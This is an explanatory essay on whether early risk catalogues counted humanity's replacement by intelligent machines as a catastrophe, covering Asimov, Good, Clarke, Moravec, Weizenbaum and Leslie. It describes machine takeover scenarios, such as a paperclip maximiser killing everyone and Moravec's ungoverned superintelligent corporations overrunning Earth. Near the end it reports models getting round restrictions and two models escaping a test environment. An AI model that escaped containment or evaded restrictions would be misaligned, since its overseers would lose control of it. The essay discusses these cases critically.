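# Whether humanity's replacement by intelligent machines counted as a catastrophe in early risk catalogues

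## What counts as a catastrophe, and what was said before 1988

Since the late 1970s a handful of scientists and philosophers have written risk catalogues, which are surveys that list and compare the ways humanity might come to an end, such as asteroid strikes, nuclear war and engineered disease. Most entries obviously belong there. Intelligent machines are harder to place because they might outlive the people who built them and carry on a civilisation of their own. The writers disagreed about whether that would be a disaster or a kind of continuation.

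In one hypothetical case, people build machines more capable than themselves over several centuries, and the machines look after them well. Each generation has fewer children than the last. Nobody starves or dies by violence, and the last human dies old and comfortable. By then the machines have reached other stars and are still spreading. Should a list of disasters include this case alongside an asteroid impact?

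This report considers an extreme form of replacement, in which the human species dies out or becomes negligible while intelligent machines carry on. The word "replacement" implies no judgement. Four catalogues matter most here. The earliest is *A Choice of Catastrophes* (1979), by the novelist and science writer Isaac Asimov. In *The End of the World* (1996), the philosopher John Leslie asked whether computers that took over would be conscious. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) defined the danger in terms of "Earth-originating intelligent life", without mentioning the human species. The fourth is *Our Final Century* (2003), by the astronomer Martin Rees. The roboticist Hans Moravec had argued in 1988 that the machines would be humanity's children and that people should be glad of them.

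The comfort of the last humans matters in this case. Émile Torres (2025), in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics*, separates Going Extinct, the process of dying out, from Being Extinct, the state that follows. Some people think extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths along the way. This case involves neither, so they have nothing to object to. Anyone who still thinks it a catastrophe must be objecting to the world that follows, in which somebody, or something, is still active.

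That last fact also weakens a famous argument. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99 per cent of humanity and a war that kills everyone. Most people see a larger difference between peace and the first war, but Parfit saw a larger one between the two wars, because killing the last one per cent also prevents all future people from existing. Torres cites Carl Sagan's estimate that 500 trillion people could live on Earth if humanity lasts another ten million years. Parfit's reasoning works well if extinction leaves a dead planet. In the opening case, machines fill the future, and whether anything comparable to Parfit's loss has happened depends on whether their existence is worth anything. His scenarios can't settle that because none of them includes machines.

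### Terminal and final extinction

Torres (2023), in *AI and the threat of "human extinction"*, distinguishes terminal extinction, the permanent disappearance of *Homo sapiens*, from final extinction, which also requires that no successors remain. A terminal extinction that leaves successors is therefore not final.

The opening case is terminal extinction without final extinction, because the last human has died but the machines remain. Torres discusses nearly the same case, in which computer scientists create a population of intelligent machines and *Homo sapiens* then gradually dies out.

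A successor, in this usage, is anything that comes after humanity. Torres applies the term even to the machine in a standard AI risk example, which is built to make as many paperclips as possible and kills everyone to use the atoms in their bodies. Because the machine still exists after humanity is gone, the extinction does not count as final. The table classifies this outcome and some others.

| Outcome | Terminal extinction? | Final extinction? |
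|---|---|---|
| An asteroid kills everyone and leaves no machines running | Yes | Yes |
| The last humans die in comfort while their machines spread through space | Yes | No |
| A paperclip-making machine kills everyone and carries on | Yes | No |
| Genetically altered descendants thrive and the last unaltered humans die out | Yes | No |
| A few humans live on beside a vast machine civilisation | No | No |

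The three middle rows have the same entries, though hardly anyone would feel the same about all three. The last row shows that replacement does not require extinction, since a species can survive but become negligible.

Torres needs a further notion, normative extinction, to distinguish a welcome successor from a paperclip maker. In normative extinction, humanity has successors, but they lack something they ought to have, with consciousness the usual example. Most of the disagreement about replacement is over what successors ought to have.

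Torres's terms come from an argument against many technologists who warn about "human extinction." Truthdig's *A Tale of Two Extinctions* charges that they mean only final extinction and would accept terminal extinction once worthy successors exist. The distinction is useful even to a reader who doubts this charge, because "humanity" is ambiguous. Many futurists define it to include any successors, biological or not, and some add that the successors must have a moral status comparable to that of humans, meaning that their interests must count for as much. Under such a definition, the opening case may involve no human extinction at all. Torres points out that two people can then agree that humanity must survive while one wants to preserve the species and the other wants to replace it.

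Finneron-Burns observes in *'Humanity'* that philosophers also use "extinction" in many different ways, with no clear agreement on its meaning. Even the newer terms get mixed up. In a comment under Daily Nous' *What Do Philosophers Think About Human Extinction?*, someone who wrote a survey on the subject took "terminal extinction" to include leaving no successors, which is the meaning given above for final extinction.

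### Five grounds for calling replacement a continuation

Anyone who denies that the opening case is a disaster needs a reason to treat the machines' future as, in some sense, humanity's own. Five reasons come up repeatedly. They are easy to confuse because an optimist tends to imagine a future in which all five hold, but each can hold without the others.

The simplest argument that replacement is not a catastrophe is *descent*. People made the machines, so the machines are humanity's offspring, and parents do not usually think it a catastrophe when their children outlive them. But this is true of any machine that people build, and the paperclip maker is as much a child of humanity as a kinder machine would be. Descent may therefore give people a reason to care how the machines get on, but it is no basis for judging whether they deserved to inherit humanity's place. Torres describes the paperclip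 maker's act as parricide, which accepts that the machine is humanity's child and still counts the act as a killing.

*Survival as uploads* is a much stronger claim. An upload is a mind transferred from a brain to a computer that reproduces the brain's processes. If the transfer preserves the person, *Homo sapiens* could vanish without anyone having died, and the uploads would not be heirs but the original people. Some people have acted on this hope. Torres reports that in 2018 Sam Altman, who heads the AI company OpenAI, was one of 25 people who signed up with the firm Nectome to have their brains preserved. The claim depends on whether the upload is the same person or only an excellent copy. If it is a copy, the person has died and left behind something with the same memories, which is at best an unusually close form of descent. The argument also doesn't apply to machines that were never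 people, which include all the machines in the opening case.

Whether replacement counts as a catastrophe may also depend on *consciousness*. Torres sets out the standard thought experiment, a world exactly like this one, in which the inhabitants run experiments, write poetry and drink in bars, except that none of them experiences anything. Many people would call that world worthless, since nothing in it is good or bad for anyone. On their view, a galaxy of unconscious machines is no better than an empty one, and the opening case would be as bad as final extinction after all.

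The thought experiment also shows how hard the condition would be to check. The two worlds are defined to look the same from outside, so a machine's behaviour could not settle whether it is conscious. Gray (2023), in *The human era is ending*, thinks conscious machines are entirely possible. Gray argues that minds evolved in a material world, so matter can become self-aware, and that a mind in a machine would be no more mysterious than a mind in a cat. This is a fair reply to anyone who rules out machine consciousness in advance, but it does not help determine whether a particular machine is conscious. Consciousness would also not be enough for most people, because a conscious successor could be wretched or cruel.

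This leads to the test of *shared values*, under which machines continue humanity if they care about what humans care about, such as friendship, fairness or music. The paperclip maker fails this test even if it is conscious. It is unclear how much has to carry over. People disagree with one another about what matters, and still more with their ancestors, without anyone concluding that humanity has ended. People are also tempted to save their own favourite values and forget the rest. Gray complains that thinkers who look forward to a superhuman species always imagine it as more knowing, and never as more playful or funnier. He suspects they are picturing inflated versions of themselves.

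*Continued achievement* requires the least of the machines' inner lives, only that science continues and ships reach the next star. A person who cares chiefly about the growth of knowledge may find this sufficient, whoever does the work. But the unconscious world in the thought experiment also has plenty of achievement, including laboratories and poetry. Anyone who relies on achievement alone has to believe that a proof or a symphony is worth having in a universe where no one will ever understand the proof or hear the symphony. That is a strong claim, though some people will accept it.

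In the opening case, we know only that the machines descend from humanity and achieve a certain amount. The case includes no uploads, and it leaves open whether the machines are conscious and what they care about. Two readers who disagree about whether it is a catastrophe may be assuming different answers to those questions rather than judging the same case differently.

Others will object even if every open question is settled favourably. They value this species in particular, much as someone may value a language and not be consoled when a better one replaces it. Torres, for example, writes in Truthdig that *Homo sapiens*, for all its flaws, should survive and flourish. None of the five grounds answers this objection, because each offers something in place of the species.

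### Butler, Good and Clarke

The idea that machines might succeed humanity is older than the computer. In 1863, four years after Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, the English writer Samuel Butler sent a letter to a New Zealand newspaper in which he treated machines as a new form of life that was evolving with human help. He argued that people were making their own successors, and expected that "the time will come when machines will hold the real supremacy over the world", as Gray quotes him.

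Butler's machines would keep people much as people keep horses and dogs, and would treat them well. The letter therefore has both the descent and the comfort of the opening case. Butler saw that a gentle replacement differs from a violent one, but he still ended the letter by calling for war to the death against every machine. He was a satirist, and it is difficult to say how far he meant any of this.

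A century later the mathematician I. J. Good, who had broken codes at Bletchley Park during the war, proposed a mechanism for this idea. In a 1965 paper he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human, however clever. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines, which could design better ones still. He called this an intelligence explosion and said it would leave human intelligence far behind. Good claimed that the survival of man depended on building the first such machine early, and he did not see the explosion as a threat. Gray links this confidence to the war, when Good had seen a machine help to save a civilisation. Good allowed that the new machines would cause problems such as unemployment, but said they would be clever enough to compensate for them.

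By 1998 Good had changed his mind. In an autobiographical fragment written in the third person, which Gray quotes, he said he now suspected that "survival" should read "extinction". He thought international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over, and that people were lemmings. According to Gray, Good expected the machines to rewrite their own programming until the rules that made them friendly to humans had weakened. They would not hate anyone, but if they then destroyed humanity by accident, they would not care.

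Good's forecast reversed completely, but his standard of value seems to have stayed the same. In 1965 he recommended the machine because he thought it would keep humans alive, and in 1998 he feared it because he thought it would not. He doesn't suggest in either passage that the machines' own future might make up for the loss of humanity, and his comparison of humans to lemmings implies that he thought the outcome was bad. This evidence is only a sentence or two from each end of a long career, so it can't support a firm conclusion, but it places Good among those who thought terminal extinction was bad enough to count as a catastrophe.

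The novelist Arthur C. Clarke was less sure that the outcome had to be judged by its effect on humans. In *The Mind of the Machine*, a 1968 essay for Playboy, he repeated Good's argument about self-improving machines and his remark that people had played with fire before and it had helped to keep the other animals at bay. This time, Clarke replied, "we may be the 'other animals'; and look what's happened to them." He also quoted the MIT computer scientist Marvin Minsky, who had wondered whether people could keep control of superior machines, "assuming that we would want to". Clarke called that phrase ominous and thought that very few studies of computers, if any, had addressed it.

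Clarke asked, as unemotionally as he could, "In an automated world run by machines, what is the optimum human population?" He noted that many equations have zero as a possible solution, which mathematicians call trivial, but here it would be far from trivial, "at least from our self-centered viewpoint." He then argued for a small number. The astronomer Fred Hoyle had once told him that there was no point in a world with more people than one could get to know in a lifetime, which gives between 10,000 and 100,000. Clarke allowed generously for duplication and wastage and arrived at a million, when the world's population had already passed three billion.

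Clarke's tone is playful, but his method is odd. He worked out how many people the world would require once machines did its work, as if people were needed only as workers. That method gives no obvious reason to stop at a million, and only his aside about a self-centred viewpoint keeps the argument from reaching zero, the figure he had just mentioned.

Clarke went on to describe a pleasant future. Humans are no longer the dominant species and are fairly rare and probably nomadic, on a planet that has largely returned to wilderness. The machines pursue their own culture in the deep sea or in orbit. The two societies have little contact and do not fight. Clarke compared the humans to the Amish of Pennsylvania, who prosper within a larger society while refusing its technology, and he thought the arrangement could stay stable for many centuries. In the long run, "our mechanical offspring" would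 move on to goals that humans could not comprehend. Perhaps they would head out into the galaxy and return the Solar System to humans, who would no longer want the trouble of running it.

Two of the five grounds appear here. The word "offspring" is a claim of descent, and Clarke treated the making of a successor as a point to which science, the long quest for knowledge, had brought mankind. The essay closes with the suggestion that humanity's role may be to create God, after which its work will be done and it can play. Clarke gave up shared values without apparent regret, since the offspring's goals would be "wholly incomprehensible" to their makers. He quoted Minsky's expectation that the phenomena people associate with consciousness would appear as machines improved, but he did not make the successors' worth depend on it. His future belongs in the last row of the table, replacement with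 a human remnant still enjoying itself, and he did not say in the essay what he would have thought of the same machines if no humans survived.

### Asimov's five classes

Eleven years after Clarke's essay, Asimov's *A Choice of Catastrophes* divided catastrophes into five classes, according to Kirkus Reviews. The first class would change the whole universe so that life was impossible anywhere. The second threatens the solar system, and the third the Earth. The fourth would destroy the human race, and the fifth would destroy civilisation but leave a few survivors to short and brutish lives. Asimov considered the most imminent disasters to be those within human control, including nuclear war and pollution.

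The opening case fits the wording of the fourth class, because the human race is gone and the wording makes no exception for a race that leaves machines behind. This is an inference from the classification, not evidence of how Asimov himself judged replacement by computers.

The opening case still fits the five classes awkwardly. Ranking the fourth class as worse than the fifth makes sense if whatever destroys the human race also ends civilisation, since a fourth-class disaster then includes everything lost in the fifth and more. That holds for an asteroid or a plague. In the opening case, though, the people are gone and civilisation, if what the machines have counts as one, is larger than ever. A fifth-class catastrophe leaves people alive but ends civilisation. Which of the two is worse depends on whether the machines' civilisation counts as a continuation of the human one, and the five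 classes provide no basis for deciding that.

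## Moravec's case that robots would be humanity's children, 1988 to 1999

Asimov's five classes left open whether a civilisation of machines would continue the human one, but Hans Moravec was sure that it would. In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, predicted that machines would displace humanity and invited his readers to look forward to it.

Over the next decade Moravec gave people several reasons to feel that way. Robots would be humanity's children, so people could take a parent's pride in them. People could also move their minds into machines and go on living there, and machines of the far future might bring back people who had died. A reader could accept any one of these claims and reject the others, though Moravec moved between them so easily that they can look like a single claim.

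### A genetic takeover

The argument of *Mind Children* starts from the fact that people inherit both genes and culture. Moravec used "culture" to mean the information that people produce and keep outside their genes, in nervous systems, libraries and computers. In passages reproduced on organism.earth, he wrote that genes almost totally defined the organisms from which humans evolved. Humans came to rely on culture as well, which evolves faster than genes and has sped up further since the invention of movable type.

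Culture still needs living people to carry it, but machines do a little more of that work each year. Moravec expected them to do all of it once robots could think and act like people and could repair, build and improve themselves. Human DNA would then "find itself out of a job", because culture would pass from one generation of machines to the next without human biology.

Moravec called this a genetic takeover, a phrase he borrowed from the chemist A. G. Cairns-Smith, who had proposed that life began with self-copying clay crystals and that organic molecules later took over from them. Moravec's *Human Culture* (1989), a chapter in a scholarly volume on artificial life, has the phrase in its subtitle. People, unlike clay crystals, have a stake in what comes after them and can lose by being replaced, but the comparison makes humanity's replacement look like an ordinary event in the history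 of life. Some of what people care about, such as having human grandchildren, is not information that a machine could carry for them.

Moravec wrote bluntly of a human race "swept away by the tide of cultural change" and usurped by its own artificial offspring, but he insisted in the same passage that this was not oblivion. The passage is the epigraph to *Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature*, a New Atlantis essay about "the project to make human beings extinct". The publisher's summary of the book, reproduced by the Social Science Research Council, describes "a plausible, wonderful postbiological future". The essay and the summary give the same account of Moravec's prediction and differ only over whether to welcome it.

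If Moravec's argument is right, human culture could continue without humans. That would count as a continuation of humanity only to someone who thinks culture was the part of humanity that mattered. Moravec also uses "culture" very broadly, to include lullabies as well as recipes for nerve gas, and a machine could store both without caring about them.

Moravec believed that robots would develop consciousness comparable with that of humans. A robot that plans ahead needs an internal model of its surroundings, and he saw in such models "the beginnings of awareness" from which this consciousness would evolve. He therefore did not have to defend the value of a civilisation that nobody experiences, but his case assumed that consciousness develops along with the ability to model the world, which many people dispute.

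The book also gave a date. Infobae's *En 1988 anticipó inteligencia artificial de nivel humano en 2028* (2026) and Huxiu's *汉斯·莫拉维克* (2026), articles on an Argentine and a Chinese news site, both describe the calculation. Moravec estimated how much computing the human retina does and scaled that up to the whole brain, arriving at ten trillion operations a second. He then plotted how much computing a dollar had bought over the previous century, beginning with clerks who worked on paper, and extended the curve until it reached the brain's level in 2028. The calculation covered only hardware, and a computer as powerful as a brain is not yet a mind. But the date put the handover within the lifetimes of many of his readers, who would be the parents in his account.

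### Children who outlive their parents

Moravec thought people would live well on the robots' labour for a time. In a sentence that Infobae quotes, he wrote that the machines would sooner or later leave to seek their own fortunes, as natural children do, while humanity faded away like an ageing parent.

In *Superhumanism*, a long 1995 interview for Wired, the science fiction writer Charles Platt suggested to Moravec that the machines would break free and bring about humanity's demise. "But I don't consider it a demise," Moravec answered. He said the robots would be "a continuation of us" and would no more make humanity extinct than children make their parents' generation extinct.

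This argument has some merit. Adoptive parents also take comfort in being outlived by their children, so shared genes can't be essential to that comfort. If it comes from having someone they raised carry on after them, a robot might provide it too.

Moravec's comparison of robots to children leaves out part of the loss, though. Ordinary parents can expect human descendants, but in his story the human line ends, so the loss includes the future people whom Parfit counted.

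The analogy also obscures how the parents die. Moravec told Platt that he did not think humanity would last long once machines in space wanted the Earth for their own purposes. The takeover would be "swift and painless", because the machines would be so far beyond human understanding that people would not know what had hit them. This is hard to reconcile with a quiet fading away, and Torres's word for what the paperclip maker does, parricide, fits it better. When Moravec denied that replacement was a demise, he meant that people's deaths should count as a change of generations, not that nobody would die.

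Moravec also had a more practical argument. He told Platt that the climate may shift as it did in the ice ages, the sun may become unstable, an incurable disease may spread, or a large comet may destroy the whole ecology. He argued that humans would eventually face something they couldn't handle, and that they could survive it "by changing ourselves in the most fundamental way". On this view, intelligent machines don't belong in a catalogue of disasters, because they protect humanity against the disasters it lists.

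The protection works only if the survivors count as "ourselves". If a comet killed every human being and the robots in the asteroid belt carried on, humanity would have survived only if the robots were part of humanity. That is the point in dispute, so the comet can't be used as evidence for it. The argument is much better when applied to people who have changed themselves into something sturdier, and Moravec proposed in detail how they might do so.

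### Moving a mind into a machine

Moravec complained in *Mind Children* that death affects the two kinds of inheritance unequally. A person's genes usually live on in children and relatives, but much of what the person learned and thought is lost. He intended uploading to preserve that knowledge and thought.

Platt traces the idea to an argument at Moravec's high school, where another student said that no machine could ever be truly human. Moravec asked him to imagine replacing a person's neurons one at a time with artificial parts that did the same job. After the first replacement, the rest of the brain still receives the same signals, so the person behaves as before. The same is true after every later replacement, including the last, when no natural neurons are left. Moravec asked at what point the humanness would have disappeared.

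In his later version, a robot surgeon opens the skull of a patient who stays awake. It removes the brain slice by slice, using sensors to analyse each neuron and a computer to simulate what the neuron did. At the end the skull is empty and the simulation is running. According to Moravec, the patient never loses consciousness, and the mind is now in the machine.

Moravec considered this survival because he thought a person is a pattern, a view he called pattern identity. It holds that people consist in the processes in their heads and bodies, whatever material supports them. He contrasted it with body identity, which ties a person to one particular body. In Pörksen's *The Image of Man in Artificial Intelligence*, a conversation from about 1998, Moravec's critic Joseph Weizenbaum put the view more harshly, saying that Moravec thinks the essence of man is information and that he despises the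 body.

The pattern view fits the fact that bodies replace much of their matter over the years, and nobody thinks that people die in the process. But the neuron argument proves less than it seems to, because steps too small to notice can add up to a large change. Taking one grain from a heap of sand never stops it from being a heap, yet someone who keeps taking grains will end up without one. *30 Questions for Hans Moravec* (Gwern, 2026) includes an interview question, suggested by the language model GPT-5.5 Pro, about whether gradual substitution solves the problem of identity or just makes the copy easier to accept.

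Moravec's school argument ended with a different question: if an artificial being can act human in every way, how could anyone prove that it isn't human? Perhaps nobody could, but that doesn't help a patient deciding whether to have the operation, who wants to know whether she will wake up afterwards.

Copies are a further difficulty. Suppose the surgeon's instruments could read the brain without removing it. The simulation would start up, and the patient would get off the table with her brain intact. Both would have the pattern. If a person is only a pattern, the surgeon could now kill the patient and nobody would have died. The patient would surely dispute that. A supporter of the pattern view can reply that one person has become two, and that this seems absurd only because it has never happened before. That reply is coherent, but someone who isn't already convinced has little reason to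 accept it.

Even if a person is a pattern, Moravec's uploads might not last. He wrote in *Mind Children* that any mind hoping for immortality, whether it began as human or was wholly artificial, "must be prepared to adapt constantly from the inside". A mind that keeps rewriting its pattern to keep up with its competitors may eventually no longer be the person who uploaded. Huxiu describes the human minds in Moravec's scenario as dissolving into those of the computers. Change alone does not settle whether the person survives, since people also change a great deal between childhood and old age, but Moravec expected far larger changes and set no limit to them.

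Even successful uploading would save only the people who chose it, and the robots that take over in Moravec's story were never human.

Geraci and Robinson, in the journal Zygon, summarise Geraci's earlier case that Moravec's claims borrow their structure from Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writing, with mind set against body as software is set against hardware. Moravec, who grew up Catholic and rebelled against it as a teenager, told Platt that his ideas about resurrection were in some ways not so different from those of early theologians. This resemblance helps explain why the story appeals to people, but it doesn't show that the story is wrong.

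### Bringing back the dead

The resurrection Moravec had in mind would come much later. With enough computing power, he told Platt, machines could trace atomic events backwards in time and rebuild human civilisation, down to the atoms of everyone in it. This would take very little of their resources. He thought they would want to do it because humans would be their past, which would interest them for the same reason that the origins of life interest people today. He added that robots are much more likely to resurrect people than people's own biological children are.

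If Moravec was right, nobody would be lost for good, not even people who died long before anyone could upload. This is the most generous of his claims and the least supported. The machines would have to reconstruct the past from whatever traces it had left, and his only stated reason for thinking this possible was their overwhelming processing power. More power doesn't help if the information is gone or has spread too far through space to collect. The rebuilt people would also have to be the originals and not replicas, so the claim has all the difficulties of the pattern view. It is even harder to defend than the surgery case, because centuries might separate a death from the reconstruction, with only resemblance to connect the person who died and the one rebuilt.

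Curiosity about ancestors also may not lead to kindness towards them. Biologists, for example, are fascinated by the earliest bacteria but feel no duty to give them a good life. A machine historian who wanted to re-create the twentieth century accurately would have to re-create its wars. Moravec joked that the machines could use data compression to leave out redundant, unimportant material, which leaves open who would decide what was important.

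If re-creating people later makes up for the loss when they die, it does so however they died. By that reasoning, machines that slaughtered everyone on Earth and then rebuilt them would have done no lasting harm, and neither would a murderer whose victim the machines later restored. So the claim about resurrection can't be used to show that a gentle replacement is acceptable and a violent one is not.

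Moravec also argued that the machines would re-create human history many times, whereas the original happened at most once, so anyone living through it is probably in a re-creation. Platt concluded that the human race is then almost certainly extinct already, which would mean that humanity had been replaced without anyone noticing. Moravec thought people might as well carry on as though their world were real.

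### What competition would do to the children

In *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, Moravec (1994) drew a loose parallel between robots' abilities and animal evolution, in which the best computer-controlled robots of the day resembled simple invertebrates and would soon reach the level of reptiles. He addressed what robots would care about when he explained to Platt how he thought their characters would form.

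Moravec predicted that by about 2010 general-purpose robots would be able to switch between jobs as a games console switches between cartridges. Ten years later, a second generation would learn from experience, with internal reward and punishment signals shaping what each robot liked and disliked. The next generation would model the world and the feelings of the people in it. By around 2040, robots would do every job at least as well as people. Until then, humans would still be programming the robots, so the robots' goals would imitate human goals and household models would love their owners.

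Robots would also run companies, whose taxes would support everyone from birth. Platt asked whether companies that people had programmed to compete might look for loopholes, cheat and steal from one another. Moravec said there would have to be police provisions against rogue companies and built-in antitrust laws against very large ones. Platt objected that this meant a second set of rules for robots that broke the first, and that the whole system looked unstable. "It is unstable," Moravec agreed. Everything would depend on how people set it up, and he thought writing these laws would be the most important thing humanity ever did.

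In Moravec's scenario, the laws eventually fail. Competition pushes companies to move their factories and research into space, where there are plenty of minerals and no regulations. When one company goes out of business, it leaves behind a research division with nobody in charge, and the division becomes what Moravec called "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife". Its descendants compete for matter and sunlight. They seldom fight, because fighting wastes energy and a third party could eat the remains. Instead, each tries to spread its own way of thinking. The region they occupy grows until it reaches the Earth.

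Moravec's household robot loves its owner because people design it to be kind and keep it only if they like it. The wild machines that take over the planet come instead from an abandoned industrial project, and they then develop whatever traits help them outcompete their neighbours. Platt reports that Moravec still expected these minds to keep many human priorities, because they would develop from human programming as a child grows from its parents' DNA.

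Moravec's own theory of culture counts against this. Genes built human brains, those brains produced culture, and in his view culture is now making the genes obsolete. If humans could escape their genes so completely, it is hard to see why robots would keep human values. A trait such as kindness to the weak would last among competing machines only if it helped them or barely hindered them, a worry that other writers developed after 2001.

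Perhaps Moravec didn't need the robots to have human values. Critics told him that his future was inhuman and had no place for art or culture, and he asked Platt whether anyone really wanted "more millennia of the same old human soap opera". He said there would be far more interesting stories, and that almost everything that happened among the machines in space would be meaningful. Here he prized intelligence and variety, which are reasons to welcome any sufficiently clever civilisation, including one that had evolved near another star and had never heard of human beings. If these were his real reasons, the outcome would be just as valuable if the robots were not humanity's children.

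Moravec's second book on the subject, *Robot*, appeared in 1999 and returned to the idea of robots as humanity's children. In *Preview of a new book by Hans Moravec*, he presented it as an update and expansion of *Mind Children*, and noted that computers were now about a hundred times more powerful and that one had beaten the world chess champion. The publisher's description on AbeBooks quotes him as saying that intelligent machines will grow from humans, learn their skills and "share our goals and values", so that people can regard them as children of their minds. It adds that people will want their children to outdistance them, and that many will upload themselves and become "ex humans". According to Infobae, Moravec said while promoting the book that he could imagine no more exalted role for humanity than to produce artificial offspring that surpassed it as far as possible.

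Moravec's language was warmer than in 1988, when he had written of usurpers, but his forecast was no gentler. Huxiu describes a possible ending in which robots that evolved in space return and destroy what is left of their biological ancestors, and compares this to Oedipus killing his father. In Huxiu's account, Moravec did not long for this ending, but it doesn't seem to have troubled him much. If machines that share human goals and values would do this, the shared goals must not include keeping humans alive, which most people would rank near the top.

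### Weizenbaum and Penrose

Joseph Weizenbaum, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had as much standing in computer science as Moravec. He was famous for ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, and had since become one of the field's harshest critics. He was a German Jew whose family had fled the Nazis in 1936. Platt reports that Weizenbaum told people *Mind Children* was as dangerous as *Mein Kampf*, and Pörksen recalls him saying that Moravec was aiming at a "final solution to the question of humanity".

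When Pörksen asked what a robotics professor could have in common with the Nazis, Weizenbaum answered that great crimes require a certain picture of the victims. He said he did not mean that Moravec practised the Hitler salute in front of the mirror. The Nazis made mass murder seem legitimate by portraying Jews as vermin. Weizenbaum thought that people who come to believe a human being is only a machine for processing information, which a robot could replace, may likewise find the end of humanity bearable. He also saw in both cases a fantasy of a perfect new man that must be created whatever the consequences, though in Moravec's version no humans would remain.

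Weizenbaum thought it pointless to argue with Moravec about what was technically possible. He believed that superior robots were many generations away, if they ever came, while the degrading picture of humanity was already spreading with the authority of science. He objected to the words "nothing more than" in describing people, though he accepted that people process information and had no objection to metaphors as such.

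Pörksen replied that people have always used mechanical metaphors, such as saying that someone has a screw loose, and that individuals are not helpless before them. This seems right, though incomplete. Weizenbaum offered no evidence that readers of *Mind Children* cared less about other people afterwards, and Moravec's machines are supposed to be loved and admired, which is not how the Nazis thought of their victims' replacements. Someone who believes that people are patterns of information can still think that killing them is terrible because it destroys the pattern, and Moravec's interest in uploading began with regret at that loss.

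The comparison is stronger on consent. Platt asked Moravec about the rights of people who did not love the "rolling boulder" of progress. "They'll get used to it!" he said, and added that they would be enormously rich. He also said that nobody would force anything on anyone, since people would choose whether to buy a robot to clean the house and later whether to buy a cleverer one. But each purchase might be free and sensible without anyone getting to decide whether the human race should end, and people who bought no robots would share the result.

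Moravec's other defence was that he had little influence. He told Platt that people like him are like mosquitoes pushing at a boulder, because progress happens to people as evolution does. But *Mind Children*, published in 1988, ends with the thought that human beings, unlike evolution, have acquired partial sight and can choose their goals, and Moravec wrote there that he had been arguing for one goal in particular. Someone who recommends a goal bears some responsibility for it if people can choose. Otherwise the recommendation was pointless, though it might still be a true account of what is coming.

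Weizenbaum also remarked to Pörksen that nearly everyone in the field was a man, and he suspected these men of envying women's ability to bear children. Platt raised a similar idea when he asked whether Moravec, whom cancer treatment had left infertile, loved robots in place of the children he couldn't have. Moravec said he had been obsessed with robots long before the cancer. The researchers' motives have no bearing on whether the robots would be a continuation of humanity.

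The mathematician Roger Penrose wrote a long essay about Moravec for The New York Review of Books, which, according to Platt, twice describes some of Moravec's ideas as "horrific". Penrose is better known for arguing in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) that human understanding involves something no computation can reproduce. If this is true, it is a more serious problem for Moravec's proposal than Penrose's horror. The replacement of neurons could not begin, since no computing part would do everything that a neuron does, and the surgeon would be destroying the patient while the computer ran something that was not her mind.

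Platt records Moravec's reply to critics who held that no machine could be conscious. Moravec said a robot that understands human behaviour could be programmed to act as if it were conscious and to say that it was, and nobody could then prove otherwise. Like Gray's point about minds and matter, this is an answer to people who rule out machine consciousness in advance. But it gives no grounds for believing that a robot is conscious, because a robot programmed to claim consciousness would do so whether or not it was conscious. Moravec needed such grounds because he was asking people to welcome a future in which the machines' experiences might be the only ones left.

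### Moravec in 2026

A few years after *Robot*, Moravec stopped lecturing and publishing. He worked at a company he had co-founded to make industrial robots, and for about two decades he refused nearly all requests to talk about his forecasts. In spring 2026 he agreed to see Dan Kagan-Kans, whose profile of him appeared in New York magazine that July. Infobae and Huxiu both reported his remarks at length. At 77, he lives in a retirement community in Pennsylvania and spends most of the day in a reclining chair because of myasthenia gravis, which weakens the muscles. He passes the time talking to ChatGPT about nuclear power and starships. He thinks his 1988 forecast is more or less on schedule.

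Moravec admitted to one large mistake, which was expecting engineers to build artificial minds out of modules and specify every detail of their motives. The neural networks behind systems such as ChatGPT develop their own structure from training data, and no engineer writes their motives line by line. Geoffrey Hinton had worked on neural networks a few doors away from Moravec at Carnegie Mellon in the 1980s, but Moravec had thought them a dead end.

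As Huxiu points out, this mistake affects his argument as well as his forecast. He imagined a peaceful handover from parents to children when he believed the parents could decide what the children would want. He now says that people will have to make way for the machines in any case, that the networks' skill at getting round restrictions already shows control won't work very well, and that the machines will go their own way and evolve alongside one another. Infobae adds that OpenAI had just disclosed that two of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment. Such an escape is good evidence that these systems are hard to contain, but it gives no reason to think well of what they would do with the world, and it is much sadder to say that we can't stop our children than that they share our goals and values.

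The new machines suit Moravec's theory better in one respect than the ones he expected. They learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so they inherit the contents of libraries more directly than any hand-built module could have. But learning what people have written about friendship doesn't necessarily make a system care about friends.

Moravec also recalled a debate with Weizenbaum in Germany, before an audience that was on Weizenbaum's side, in which Weizenbaum accused him of talking about the genocide of biological humanity. Moravec's response was that no species lasts forever. Infobae reports that he said this to Weizenbaum, while Huxiu reports that he only thought it. It is a weak answer in either case, because the fact that everyone dies eventually is no defence to a charge of murder. It does answer someone who thinks that humanity must never end, but Weizenbaum objected that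 Moravec seemed content for people's own creations to end it.

Moravec has not withdrawn the idea that machines will succeed humanity, but he talks about it less passionately than he once did and seems a little embarrassed by his earlier excitement. He no longer wants to be uploaded, because it sounds uncomfortable and painful, and he says that even in the 1990s he never expected to live long enough for it. He told a visitor that he doesn't know what happens after death.

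## Leslie's catalogue of 1996 and the question of conscious computers

In *The End of the World* (1996), the philosopher John Leslie listed computers among the things that might end humanity. Moravec was then telling interviewers that robots would continue it. Leslie taught at the University of Guelph in Ontario and had written widely on the philosophy of cosmology. His publisher described the book as the first comprehensive survey of its kind, although Asimov's had appeared seventeen years earlier. Leslie also included a theory of why human extinction would be bad, which Asimov's five classes lacked and which can be used to consider the case of machines.

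### Where computers stand in the list

The electrical engineer Ronald Bracewell reproduced Leslie's list in *Apocalypse sooner or later* (1996), a review in Times Higher Education. Leslie classed seven risks, from nuclear war to disease, as already well recognised. He thought people often overlooked the others, which he divided into natural and man-made disasters. "Disasters connected with computers" is fourth of the nine man-made disasters, after an unwillingness to rear children, genetic engineering and nanotechnology. Annihilation by extraterrestrials comes later in the same group.

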